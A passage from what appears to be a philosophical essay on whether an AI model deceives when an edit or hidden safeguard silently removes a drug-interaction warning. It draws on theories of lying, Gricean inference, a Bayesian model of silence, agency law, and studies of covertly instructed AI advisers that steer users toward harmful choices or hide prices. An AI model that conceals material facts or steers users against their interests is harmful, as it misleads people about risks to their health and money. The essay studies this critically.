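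The harder problem with version A is that the customer may never have thought about blood thinners, in which case he lacks a true belief about them but holds no false one. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, in a 1977 article, count leaving someone without a true belief as deception too. They distinguish four possible effects on a person: she can acquire a false belief, keep one that she would otherwise have lost, lose a true belief, or fail to acquire one. The deceiver can cause each effect by doing something (deception by commission) or allow it to happen (deception by omission), which makes eight kinds in all. Hiding part of a newspaper so that a reader won't learn of an earthquake is deception by commission, while knowing about the earthquake and not mentioning it is deception by omission. Chisholm and Feehan rank this last kind as the least bad of the eight, and call it deception only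 in a qualified sense.

Mahon, in *Secrets vs. Lies*, argues that leaving someone ignorant isn't deception. (Mahon also wrote the encyclopedia entry, so its similar objection is not independent support.) He holds that deception produces mistakes, such as thinking that Riga is the capital of Estonia, rather than ignorance, such as not knowing what the capital is. Chisholm and Feehan themselves acknowledge that Augustine and Aquinas allowed people to hide the truth and did not call this deception. Fallis also reserves the word "deception" for cases involving false beliefs, but he thinks that leaving people ignorant is "arguably on the same ethical footing", because it too manipulates what they know and therefore what they do. Mahon replies that this would make a passenger who doesn't mention his tumour to the stranger in the next seat as blameworthy as a father who doesn't tell his children.

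Chisholm and Feehan's category is too broad to help with silent omissions. It counts versions B and C as deception along with version A, because in all three the customer leaves without knowing about blood thinners. The complaint about Fable was that users could not tell a restricted answer from an ordinary one, and a definition that groups an open refusal with version A cannot account for this complaint.

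Mahon's distinction doesn't settle version A either, because the customer can be ignorant about one thing and mistaken about another. He doesn't know about the interaction, and he may also mistakenly believe that the list covers the serious dangers. If the pharmacist intended him to believe this, she has deceived him even on the traditional definition. In version C he knows just as little about blood thinners, but he knows that he hasn't been given an answer.

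### Withholding and concealing

Carson has the most detailed vocabulary for acts that fall short of deception. A review of his 2010 book *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists withholding information, concealing information, telling a half-truth and keeping someone in the dark among the concepts he treats. According to his definition, quoted by Mahon, one person keeps another in the dark about a fact by actively and intentionally preventing her from learning it. He also does so by not telling her, if he knows she wants the information and he could easily give it, or if people in his position are expected to provide it. Under this definition, Carson doesn't keep his neighbour in the dark by never mentioning that he used to be a Cub Scout.

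Carson holds that withholding information can amount to deception where there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. The pharmacist in version A has such an obligation. Mahon objects that Carson has described the same conduct twice, since a person whose role requires him to inform others would be deceiving them and not just keeping them in the dark. But Carson writes only that withholding *can* be deception in these circumstances, and elsewhere he describes deception as, roughly, intentionally causing false beliefs. A pharmacist who openly refuses to answer may well breach her professional duty, but she doesn't give anyone a false belief.

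Mahon prefers to divide the cases by relevance. A speaker who doesn't mention something irrelevant to the conversation is reticent, and one who doesn't mention something relevant keeps a secret. Versions B and C are secrets in this sense, and so is version A, unless the pharmacist wants the customer to believe something false, which would make it attempted deception. Mahon thinks keeping secrets always needs some moral justification, though a weaker one than lying does.

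Jennifer Lackey keeps the requirement that a liar must state something he believes to be false, but replaces the intention to cause a false belief with an intention to be deceptive, which for her includes hiding evidence or keeping it secret. Concealing a fact takes more than withholding it, since a person can fail to offer a fact without doing anything to hide it. On Lackey's account, the pharmacist in version A does not lie, but she is being deceptive if she uses the three points to keep the fourth hidden. Version B is harder to classify because the pharmacist still keeps the fourth point secret but announces that there is a secret. If Lackey's "keeping evidence secret" covers this, her account has the same fault as Chisholm and Feehan's.

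These distinctions also separate an editor from the silent pharmacist, who just doesn't speak. The model's answer is a silent omission, but the editor acts to produce it, by stopping a warning that the model would otherwise have given. This is much more like hiding part of the newspaper. It fits Carson's description of actively preventing someone from learning a fact, and it looks like concealment on Lackey's account as well.

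### A break in the scale

In *The morality of deception*, Lycan argues that merely not revealing something one knows differs greatly, and in principle, from lying or positively misleading. People often talk as though the difference were gradual, on a single scale that runs from outright lies through misleading, concealing and withholding to a mere lack of transparency, with each step less deceptive and less objectionable. Lycan allows that silence sometimes deceives, and that it is sometimes wrong for other reasons. He also pays special attention to how answers relate to questions.

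The break is easy to see if we compare D with C, where the pharmacist reveals nothing and suggests nothing. Version A is harder to classify because it has features of both sides. The pharmacist doesn't reveal the interaction, but she answers a question about what the customer should know with three statements. Fallis counts half-truths as deceptive omissions, and says that such omissions can be as common, misleading and dangerous as outright lies. If the three points mislead the customer because the fourth is missing, version A is a half-truth and belongs on the misleading side of Lycan's break, even though the customer is misled by something the pharmacist didn't say.

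### Barber's dishonest speech

Barber thinks the line between lying and misleading is in the wrong place. He defines lying as saying something one knows to be untrue, and proposes a wider category, dishonesty, for *expressing* something one knows to be untrue, for example by saying it or hinting at it.

He defines an expressive act as one that a person can perform only by intending others to recognise it. Asking the time requires this intention, but kicking a ball does not. An expressive act expresses a claim if it can also be true or false. If a man wants his neighbour to believe, wrongly, that there are foxes in the area, he could remark that he never realised they had foxes, which would be dishonest but not a lie. He could also scatter the neighbour's rubbish over the lawn at night. That would be deception but not dishonesty, because the plan depends on the neighbour *not* recognising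 what he has done.

The same words can be honest or dishonest, depending on what the speaker means by them. Barber takes an example from Jonathan Adler in which Larry asks Mark where Laura is, unaware that Mark and Laura have just separated. Mark answers truthfully that she is away on business. He is dishonest if he takes the question to mean "is everything all right?" and intends his answer as a yes. He is honest if he is only telling Larry where she is, even though he hopes Larry will go on assuming the two are together.

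Version A divides in the same way. The pharmacist is dishonest if she means the customer to take her as saying "this is what you need to know". If she gives three true points and privately hopes he won't wonder about a fourth, she is trying to deceive him but not speaking dishonestly. The customer hears the same words in both cases. Barber faces this difficulty with a real witness, Bronston, who was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied truthfully that his company had once had one, and didn't mention his own. Whether the reply was dishonest in Barber's sense is unclear even to Barber, because the wording is the only evidence of what Bronston meant to convey.

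An editor who works in secret looks more like the man with the rubbish than like Mark, because she doesn't want users to recognise that she is telling them anything. The edit itself therefore falls outside Barber's category, but he doesn't treat such deception as milder. Victims of a lie can identify the liar and stop trusting him, whereas with planted clues "you do not poison a single well, you poison the aquifer". An edit that removes the same warning for everyone who asks about a drug fits this description fairly well.

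### Is misleading better than lying?

Many people, including many philosophers since Kant, think that someone who has to deceive should do it with true statements. If they are right, version A is morally better than D. Saul disagrees. She argues that a lie and a misleading truth told for the same purpose and with the same result differ only in method, and that the method matters no more than a murderer's choice between a knife and a gun. She advises someone who has decided to deceive to "just go ahead and lie".

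Barber replies that methods sometimes do matter. Someone who wants his neighbour's bicycle should ask for it rather than steal it, even if he would get it either way, because theft breaks a rule on which the practice of ownership depends. Seana Shiffrin makes a similar case against lying. She argues that moral life depends on reliable communication, which in turn depends on people being able to take one another's words at face value. Barber accepts that this explains what is wrong with lying, but thinks it applies equally to false hints. He also denies that a hint is less wrong because the speaker can disown it later, since a shoplifter who can claim he forgot the items in his bag is as much a thief as one who cuts off the security tags.

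Webber (2023) holds that lying is generally worse than misleading, since the wrong of deception comes from our need to rely on one another for information. According to Barber, Webber argued earlier that a person caught lying loses credibility in both what she states and what she implies, whereas a person caught misleading may lose it only in what she implies. Clea Rees reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that a misleader exploits a listener's trust both in what the speaker states and in what she implies, while a liar exploits only one of these kinds of trust.

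Barber also replies to Webber that a killing with a Luger is always a killing with a gun, and the reverse isn't true, but killing with some other gun is no less terrible. That is a fair point about the wrongness of the act, but it doesn't answer Webber's point about credibility, which matters in practice in the medicine case. A customer who discovers version A can no longer assume that the pharmacist's lists are complete, but he can protect himself by asking whether they are. After discovering D, he can't rely on the pharmacist's answer either. This is a reason to worry more about D, even if Saul is right that the pharmacist deserves as much blame for A.

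### What ordinary speakers call a lie

Chernak and colleagues tested whether ordinary speakers accept that people can lie by omission. They ran five preregistered experiments online with adults in the United States. In the first, participants read about Mary and Bob, who own a painting supplies shop. Mary asks Bob to tell her when they are running short of lime-green paint. Bob doesn't want to buy any more, so when the paint runs low he either says nothing or tells her they have plenty. Participants then said whether Bob had lied.

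| Experiment | Participants | How they answered | Called the silence a lie | Called the false statement a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | Yes or no | 58% | 92% |
| 2, Bob had refused to keep Mary informed | 51 | Yes or no | 41% | not tested |
| 2, Bob had agreed to keep Mary informed | 54 | Yes or no | 85% | not tested |
| 3 | 105 | Ticked all that applied | 6% | 83% |
| 4, low stakes | 105 | Ticked all that applied | 14% | 91% |
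| 4, high stakes | 105 | Ticked all that applied | 25% | 96% |
| 5, six different stories | 616 | Ticked all that applied | 15% | 87% |

The drop from 58% to 6% between the first and third experiments came from changing the question. The story was the same, but participants could now tick any of four descriptions: that Bob had withheld information, told Mary they had enough, lied to her, or misled her. Nearly everyone who read about the silence ticked "withheld". Chernak and colleagues suspect that some people in the first experiment answered yes because it was the only way to express disapproval. They conclude that people who call an omission a lie mostly do so because they lack a better word, though they regard their findings as strong initial evidence rather than proof.

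In the fourth experiment, the paint was either running low or had tested positive for toxins. More people called the silence a lie when there were toxins, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each group had about 50 people, too few to reliably detect a modest effect.

The second experiment is the most relevant to pharmacists and AI assistants. When Bob had accepted responsibility for keeping Mary informed, 85% of participants called his silence a lie, about twice as many as when he had refused. This resembles Carson's view that a promise or duty can turn withholding into deception. But Chernak and colleagues consider the result inconclusive, because participants may have taken Bob's silence as an agreed signal that there was enough paint, or thought that he lied earlier, when he agreed in bad faith. The experiment also used the yes-or-no question that seems to have inflated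 the first result, and no later experiment combined Bob's agreement with the list of four descriptions.

In the third experiment, only 25% of participants ticked "misled" for Bob's silence. This is weak evidence against the view that silent omissions mislead, because Bob's silence is a pure omission, with no statement for it to render incomplete. In none of the stories that Chernak and colleagues describe does Mary get a true but partial answer like the one in version A. The descriptions also did not include "deceived", and Bob was always a person rather than a language model. In an experiment closer to the medicine case, Mary would ask which paints are running low, and Bob would name three of the four.

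### Verdicts on the four versions

The table applies each account to the pharmacist, who knows about the interaction and deliberately leaves it out. Versions B and C share a column because each account gives the same result for both.

| Account | A: three points, no notice | B and C: notice or refusal | D: "yes, that's everything" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional definition of lying | Not a lie | Not a lie | Lie |
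| Saul | Misleading at most | Neither lying nor misleading | Lie |
| Traditional definition of deceiving | Deception, if she meant him to think the list complete and he does | Not deception | Deception, if he believes her |
| Chisholm and Feehan | Deception | Deception, of the mildest kind | Lie and deception |
| Carson | Deception, if her duty leads him to expect the full list | Withholding | Lie |
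| Lackey | Deceptive if she is hiding the fact, but not a lie | Unclear | Lie |
| Mahon | Secret, or attempted deception if she wants him to believe something false | Secret | Lie |
| Fallis | Half-truth, a deceptive omission | Leaves him ignorant | Lie |
| Lycan | Misleading if the answer suggests completeness, otherwise non-disclosure | Non-disclosure | Lie |
| Barber | Dishonest only if she means to convey completeness | Not dishonest | Lie, and so dishonest |

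The accounts agree about D because the speaker knowingly says something false. If an edited model answers "yes", that answer is also false, but whether anyone has lied depends on who, if anyone, knows it is false.

They also agree that A is not a lie, but disagree about how to classify it. Chisholm and Feehan call it deception whatever the customer concludes. For most of the others, the classification depends on whether the answer makes the customer falsely believe that nothing important is missing, and on whether the pharmacist intended this.

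Barber mentions Adler's idea of an all-purpose final question for witnesses, which asks whether they know of any other relevant facts. A pharmacist who has given version A and is then asked this by the customer must supply the warning, admit that she is holding something back, refuse to answer, or lie. The question is less useful with an edited model, because the result may be version D.

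## What a reader infers from silence

A list of true statements can give a reader a false belief only if the reader draws a conclusion from what the list leaves out. In version A, the model makes three points about the medicine, and the reader may conclude that the medicine has no dangerous interactions. That conclusion is often reasonable, but the reader's confidence in it should depend on how reliably the model would have mentioned an interaction. An internal edit can change this reliability without the reader's knowledge.

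### Grice's maxim of quantity

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known explanation of such inferences. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that people in conversation usually share some purpose and expect one another to contribute what that purpose requires. His first maxim of quantity is to be "as informative as is required" at that point in the exchange. In his example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. Likewise, someone who asks what to know before taking a medicine expects to hear about any serious interaction.

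Grice also lists ways a speaker can fail to follow a maxim. They may break it quietly and so, in some cases, be "liable to mislead", as in version A. They may opt out openly, for example by saying that their lips are sealed, as in versions B and C. Or they may be unable to say more without going beyond their evidence. An unedited model that had never learned of the interaction would be in this last position, and its three points could match version A word for word.

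Grice thought for a time that these expectations might resemble a contract. A stranded motorist has some hope that a passer-by will help, but expects much more once the passer-by has started working on the engine. Grice dropped the idea as a general account because it fits quarrels and letter writing badly, but it fits version A well. A reader likewise expects more from a model that has started to list the precautions than from one that refuses to answer.

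According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), Grice focused on cases where the parties communicate to achieve a shared goal and know that they are doing so. Whether a language model can meet either condition is debatable, but the reader's inference from silence doesn't depend on it. People rely on the silence of a smoke alarm without thinking that the alarm shares their goals. They only need to believe that it usually sounds when there is a fire.

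### How much the silence should count

Let p be the chance, before the reader asks, that the medicine has a serious interaction. Let m be the chance that the model mentions the interaction if there is one, and assume that it never invents one. The model can then be silent because an interaction exists and it fails to mention it, which has probability p(1−m), or because there is no interaction, which has probability 1−p. Bayes' rule gives the reader's belief after the silence:

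P(interaction, given silence) = p(1−m) / [p(1−m) + (1−p)]

With p = 0.2 and m = 0.95, this is 0.01 / 0.81, or about 1.2%. It may be easier to see with 1,000 medicines, of which 200 have a serious interaction. The model mentions 190 of these and is silent about the other 810 medicines, only ten of which have one. (If the model also gave false warnings about a tenth of the safe medicines, the figure would be 1.4%, so the assumption about false alarms matters little here.)

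Now suppose an edit has set m to 0. The model is silent about all 1,000 medicines, including the 200 that have an interaction. Its silence carries no information, so the probability of an interaction is still 20%. A reader who doesn't know about the edit will still believe it is 1.2%, which is too low by a factor of about 16, and so won't phone a pharmacist even if they would do so over a 5% risk.

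Logic textbooks often treat reasoning from missing evidence as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, defend some versions as legitimate probabilistic reasoning and consider the textbook examples weak rather than unsound. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, explain the difference with Bertrand Russell's example of a teapot orbiting the Sun, too small to detect from Earth. We would have no evidence of the teapot whether or not it was there, so the lack of evidence should not change our minds. Similarly, after an edit sets m to 0, the model would not mention the drug interaction whether or not it existed, but the reader still thinks the model would have detected it.

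After the edit, the answer misleads readers when the medicine has a serious interaction, as it does in the medicine case. For the 800 medicines without one, a reader who concludes that there is none is right, though without good grounds.

### What a notice changes

In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a driver is low on petrol and a passenger mentions a station around the corner. The driver infers that it is open. If the passenger adds that he doesn't know whether the station is open, the inference no longer holds. A notice about omissions can cancel the reader's inference in the same way, but how much it cancels depends on what the notice covers.

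Suppose the reader knows that an edit affects the same share e of answers whether or not there is an interaction to hide. The chance of a mention then falls from m to m(1−e).

| What the reader knows | Chance of a mention, if an interaction exists | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|
| No answers are edited | 95% | 1.2% |
| 0.03% of all answers are edited | 94.97% | 1.2% |
| 30% of answers on this topic are edited | 66.5% | 7.7% |
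| Half the answers on this topic are edited | 47.5% | 11.6% |
| This answer is edited | 0% | 20% |

The 0.03% figure, which Willison quoted, is Anthropic's estimate for Fable's hidden safeguard. A reader who knew only this figure would have almost no reason to change her mind about any particular answer. She would be right to ignore it if the edits affected answers at random, but on the rough estimate given earlier, the share could have been as high as 30% in the most affected organisations, so she needs to know the rate for questions like hers.

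Even a rate for the right topic gives most readers the wrong number. If half the answers are edited, 11.6% is correct on average over all the silent ones, but a reader whose answer was edited should believe 20%, and a reader whose answer was not should believe 1.2%. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical study of AI advisers that tilt their advice towards what people want to believe, reaches a similar result. Sophisticated readers correct for the predictable part of the tilt but still learn less, because the adviser's messages depend less on the facts. Readers who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information.

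A notice in the answer itself restores 20%, provided it appears on every edited answer, including those with no interaction to remove. "This assistant does not discuss drug interactions" would be such a notice. The one in version B, that the model has withheld some safety information, tells the reader more, because there must have been something to withhold. She should then think a serious interaction much more likely than 20%. (Whether a given notice is adequate depends on more than this calculation.)

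### Where the inference weakens

If the reader asks for only one tip, the maxim of quantity requires only one. Suppose that when there is an interaction, an unedited model would choose it as the tip 30% of the time (m = 30%). After silence, the reader should put the probability of an interaction at 14.9%, and an edit that removes the warning raises the correct figure only to 20%. Under a strict word limit, with m at 60%, she should put it at 9.1%. These values of m are invented, and they may be too low for a danger as serious as major bleeding. A model that puts the most urgent point first would mention the interaction even in a single tip, so its absence would be almost as reassuring as its absence from a full list.

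The inference also depends on the kind of fact that is missing. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models whose operators' commercial interests conflicted with the user's. Most favoured the company in many situations, and some concealed prices. But every product on sale has a price, so a shopper who doesn't see one knows it is missing and can ask. A medicine may or may not have a dangerous interaction, so a reader who sees no warning can't tell whether one was left out.

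This would change if the model normally gave an explicit all-clear, such as "there are no serious interactions". Let c be the chance that it gives one when there are no serious interactions. The term (1−p) in the formula becomes (1−p)(1−c). With m = 0.95 and c = 0.9, a reader who finds neither a warning nor an all-clear should put the chance of a serious interaction at 11.1% rather than 1.2%. An edit that suppressed the whole subject would also remove the all-clears, and a reader used to seeing them might notice. Similarly, a reference letter that praises only a candidate's punctuality can raise doubts because the reader expected it to discuss the candidate's work.

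Silence can even raise a reader's belief in the hidden fact, if the source has a motive to hide it but is reluctant to lie. With m = 0 and c = 0.9, the reader's belief rises from 20% to 71%. Young and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. Their 325 British participants read eight dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about a tax reform, then rated what a listener should believe about the reform's success. They took the silence as a sign that the reform had failed. The effect was stronger when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member of parliament, who might not know the answer. It was also stronger when the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal, than when a journalist asked it in the street.

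The researchers put a separate group's estimates of the politicians' bias, expertise and need for accuracy into a Bayesian model, and its predictions explained 98% of the variation between the eight average ratings. Eight is a small number of averages, and individual ratings would vary much more. The larger difficulty in applying the result to silent omissions is that one character in each dialogue said outright that the politician had ignored the question, so participants didn't have to notice the silence themselves. The politician's conduct is therefore closer to version C than to version A, where the reader sees an answer and has no obvious reason to think about what is missing.

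People also don't always discount a source they know to be partial. In an online experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. Its influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. Participants who learned of that interest should have given less weight both to the chatbot's praise and to its silence about drawbacks. The experiment doesn't separate the two, but it gives reason to doubt that a reader told about edits will move from 1.2% to anything like the correct figure.

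Some readers don't rely on the list being complete. One may only want to know whether to take the medicine with food, another may plan to read the leaflet anyway, and a third may already know about the interaction. None of them infers anything from the silence, so version A doesn't mislead them about the interaction, although the first may remain unaware of it.

### Advisers with hidden objectives

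People may not notice that an adviser is working against them, even over a long conversation. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 14 September 2026). An earlier version, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), describes the study design in detail.

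The 233 participants each considered three scenarios, either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as handling a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario described a person's needs and gave four options, one of which met those needs best. In the financial scenarios, the worse options included a product that did not exist and one with a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget. Participants rated all four options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

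The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three advisers, all based on the model GPT-4o. The first was neutral and had instructions to serve the user. The second had a hidden objective that gave it 100 points for steering the user to one particular bad option, 50 for another bad option and none for the best. The third had the same objective and a list of established manipulation tactics. All three received the participant's personality profile.

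According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the misaligned advisers multiplied the odds that people preferred the inferior option by about five to eight. The largest shift in preferences was 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) overstates this by saying that people chose badly five to eight times more often. If someone had a 20% chance of choosing badly, multiplying the odds by eight would raise that chance to 67%, a little over three times as high. The manipulation tactics did not reliably add to the effect.

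Most participants still called the misaligned advisers helpful. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% did so for the two misaligned advisers, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 86.5% and 75.6%, compared with 87.2%. Some participants mentioned possible ulterior motives without being asked. But with differences this small, an editor would learn little from satisfaction ratings about whether an edit was harming users.

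The researchers gave the advisers their objective through instructions rather than by editing the model's internals, which limits what the result can show about version A. An instructed model can plan around its goal, praise a bad option and adapt its arguments to the user, whereas an ablation may only remove a warning. The decisions were also hypothetical, and participants could see all four options throughout, so the adviser couldn't hide the best one. The experiment shows that people can find an adviser helpful while it works against them, but it doesn't measure how much they infer from a missing fact. A direct test would give readers the three points about the medicine and ask how likely a dangerous interaction is.

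Expert readers can also miss a model's harmful steering, even though they can compare its answers with what they already know. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested 225 physicians on anonymised cases from their own field, neurocritical care. Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions, one to steer them towards correct decisions and the other towards harmful ones. The harmful instructions raised the rate of harmful decisions from 2% to 49%, and clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision while using the model with harmful instructions, 141 reported nothing unusual about it.

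## Who deceives when the model does not know

The pharmacist in version A knows about the blood thinners, decides not to mention them, and gives the three points herself. An internal edit can split these roles between an editor, who knows what she has suppressed and why but never speaks to the reader, and a model, which writes the answer but may retain nothing about bleeding. The standard definition of deceiving requires one deceiver with both the intention and the knowledge. If neither the editor nor the model qualifies, perhaps nobody has deceived the reader.

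The editor may even work against what the model learned in training. Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, commits Claude to helping as well as it can or making clear where it falls short. Forethought considers it plausible in *Notes on Inference Integrity* that Fable's hidden safeguard went against that commitment.

### The argument that no one deceives

The argument has five premises:

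1. Whoever deceives a reader must intend her to hold a false belief, and must know or believe that it is false.
2. Only the model tells the reader anything.
3. The model doesn't intend her to think the list is complete, and doesn't believe that it is incomplete.
4. The editor may know and intend all this, but says nothing to the reader.
5. The editor's knowledge and intention can't be combined with the model's statements to make a deceiver.

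The conclusion is that no one deceives her.

Premise 4 matters only if a deceiver has to say something, and premise 1 does not require this. In Barber's example, a man deceives without saying anything when he scatters rubbish to make his neighbour believe there are foxes around. If the editor intends the reader to think the list is complete, and uses the model to bring that about, she meets the definition by herself and nothing needs to be combined.

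The argument also treats the model in two incompatible ways. In premise 2 it is a speaker whose words count as telling, but in premise 3 it lacks the mind a speaker would have. If the model has no beliefs or intentions, it is a device, like the fuel gauge in a used car. A dealer who rigs the gauge to read "full" deceives the buyer, and he can't defend himself by saying that he kept quiet and that gauges have no intentions. If the model does have something like beliefs, it is more like an employee whose boss has withheld the facts from him, a situation English courts have considered at length.

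### The knowing owner and the innocent agent

In *Cornfoot v Fowke* (1840), the owner of a furnished house let it through an agent, who assured the tenant that there was nothing objectionable about it. The house next door was a brothel, which the owner knew but the agent did not. When the tenant found out, he refused to take the house. The owner sued him, and the tenant pleaded fraud. The court held that the owner's knowledge and the agent's honest statement did not together amount to fraud, since neither man had meant to deceive. But according to *Agency-Fraud*, an American case comment, the judges made clear that the tenant's defence would have succeeded if the owner had expressly authorised the false statement, or had kept the agent ignorant in order to deceive the tenant.

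The same problem came before the Court of Appeal again in *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952). A married couple bought a bungalow for £2,400 through a firm of estate agents. One of the agents, Skinner, had told them that any building society would lend £1,200 on it. Cracks soon appeared, and it emerged that the building had already subsided four times, which made it unfit as security for a loan. The seller, Strain, knew facts that made Skinner's statement false, but he hadn't authorised it and didn't know Skinner was making it.

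The trial judge, Devlin, had written about this problem as a barrister. He called it a "fraudulent division" of the ingredients of fraud when the principal deliberately withholds the facts and hopes the agent will say something false, and an "innocent division" when the principal withholds them inadvertently. Devlin did not find it proved that Strain had kept his agents ignorant on purpose, and held that two innocent states of mind cannot be combined to make a dishonest one. The Court of Appeal agreed and dismissed the couple's appeal.

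So premise 5 is correct for an innocent division, but it does not excuse an editor who removes the warning so that readers will think the list is complete. The Court of Appeal accepted that a principal is liable if he "fraudulently caused an innocent agent to communicate a misrepresentation". An edit also keeps an agent ignorant more thoroughly than anything Strain could have done. Strain only had to say nothing, which is partly why his state of mind was so hard to establish, and Devlin acquitted him "with reservations". An editor has to choose a direction, a layer and a strength. If she built the direction by comparing answers that contain drug warnings with answers that don't, she can't plausibly claim that she forgot about the warnings.

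The comparison is closer for version D than for version A. Skinner's statement was false, as is the model's "yes" in D. The three points in A are true and would count as a misrepresentation only because of what they leave out. But the editor may never have expected anyone to ask "is that everything?", just as Strain didn't expect Skinner to discuss loans. *Agency-Fraud* quotes an intermediate rule from the American *Restatement of Agency* (1933), under which a principal who doesn't intend the agent to make false statements, but should know that he will, is liable as if he had made them negligently himself. An editor who has tested her model with a few follow-up questions should know that it will make false statements.

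### Wanting the content gone and wanting the reader misled

An editor can want the warning removed without wanting to mislead anyone. Suppose a company suppresses all talk of drug interactions because its lawyers fear that the model will get some of them wrong, and it wouldn't mind if every reader knew about the policy. The company may foresee that a reader will form a false belief, but it doesn't aim at that, so on the standard definition it doesn't deceive her. This defence is weaker when the company could easily have prevented the false belief with a one-line notice. Leaving the notice out is some evidence that the company preferred readers not to know, though the reason could also be carelessness or a wish to keep the answers short.

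Anthropic's stated reason for hiding Fable's safeguard is harder to treat in this way. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it. The secrecy worked only if affected users couldn't tell their answers from ordinary ones, because mistaking a weakened answer for Fable's best effort would stop a user from probing. Anthropic could reply that it had published the policy and wanted users to be uncertain about individual answers rather than mistaken about them. That fairly describes the effect on users who had read page 13 of the system card, but other users had no reason to be uncertain.

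### Definitions made for AI systems

Another reply rejects premise 1. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, points out that philosophers dispute whether current AI systems have beliefs or intentions, and that even if they agreed, it would be very hard to tell which ones a particular system had. There is no settled alternative, and Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that 39% of the 18 papers in an earlier review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception.

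Ward and colleagues (2023) stay closest to the human concept of deception. In the wording that Tarsney quotes, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief "that is not believed to be true". They formalize this in structural causal games, which model how agents' choices affect one another. Their condition on belief is slightly weaker than the traditional one, which requires the deceiver to think the belief false. A model that has lost all trace of the drug interaction may have no view on whether its list is complete, and would then meet the weaker condition. It would still lack the intention, so the model in version A doesn't deceive unless it leaves out the warning to make the reader think the list is complete. An editor who suppresses the warning for that purpose is deceiving the reader.

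*AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023) defines deception as systematically leaving people with false beliefs as a means to some end other than the truth. The system need not literally have beliefs or goals, but its behaviour must be regular rather than accidental, and must result from optimising for something other than truth. An edit that removes the warning whenever someone asks about the medicine is regular enough. But the editor is the one pursuing an end other than truth, and a vector made by subtracting two averages doesn't optimise for anything. Version A therefore fits the definition if "the system" includes the edit and the editor's purpose, and probably doesn't if it means the model alone.

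Park and colleagues seem to favour the narrower reading, since they exclude deepfakes for not involving an AI that systematically manipulates people. They also suggest asking whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human. This test doesn't help with version A, because the answer depends on whether the human knew about the fourth point.

Tarsney defines deception without referring to the speaker's mental states. For him, a statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the reader's beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. In these conditions, she has been given all the relevant information available to humanity, such as what is on the public internet, and has had enough time to think it over. He doesn't assume that she reasons well.

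Version A's answer is clearly deceptive by this standard, whatever the editor or the model intended, because it moves the reader's belief in the wrong direction. With the numbers used earlier, her belief that there is a serious interaction falls from 20% to 1.2% after the model's silence. It would presumably be close to 100% if she had seen the published drug information. The answer isn't deceptive if she reads a notice that keeps her belief at 20%.

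The verdict on the edit as a whole is less clear. Of the 1,000 medicines in the earlier example, 800 have no serious interaction, and for those the same silence moves readers towards the truth. If we measure distance as the plain difference between probabilities, and take the fully informed belief to be 0% or 100%, the average distance falls from 0.32 before the answer to 0.21 after it. By this measure, an edit that deletes every warning leaves readers better off, on average, than no answer. Tarsney suggests using Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, which counts confident errors much more heavily, and by that measure the average distance rises from 0.50 to 0.89. Kullback–Leibler divergence seems the better choice for medicines, because a confident error can be fatal.

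Tarsney's standard is also strict about well-meant omissions. Suppose an editor removes any mention of a rare side effect because it frightens people away from a safe medicine. This might be acceptable under a definition based on accuracy, since the omission could leave readers with a better estimate of the risk. But Tarsney asks what each reader would endorse after seeing everything, even if the full information would make them worry too much, so the editor can't substitute her own judgement for theirs.

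Because the definition ignores mental states, it can't distinguish an omission caused by an edit from one caused by ignorance. Tarsney's test would also count the three points as deceptive if they came from an unedited model that had never learned of the interaction. For his purposes this is an advantage, because the danger to the reader is the same. But the test evaluates only answers, so we can't use it to identify a deceiver or assign blame. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, also leaves out intent, because auditors can't identify it from a transcript. It counts a conversation as deceptive if the system conveys a material commitment that the reference facts don't support. The "yes" in version D plainly qualifies, but version A qualifies only if the auditors read the three points as a commitment that the list is complete.

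### Whose benefit?

Some definitions of deception require a benefit to the deceiver instead of an intention to deceive. Under the definition from Kenton and colleagues (2021), whom Tarsney also quotes, withholding a signal counts as deception if the receiver takes the silence to mean something false and responds in a way that would be appropriate if it were true and that benefits the signaller. Version A fits most of this definition very well, since taking the medicine is sensible if the silence means that it has no dangerous interactions. But the model gains nothing obvious from the reader's mistake, although the editor might. The same difficulty arises under Dung's account in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (2025), which requires that a system capable of deception at least be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals.

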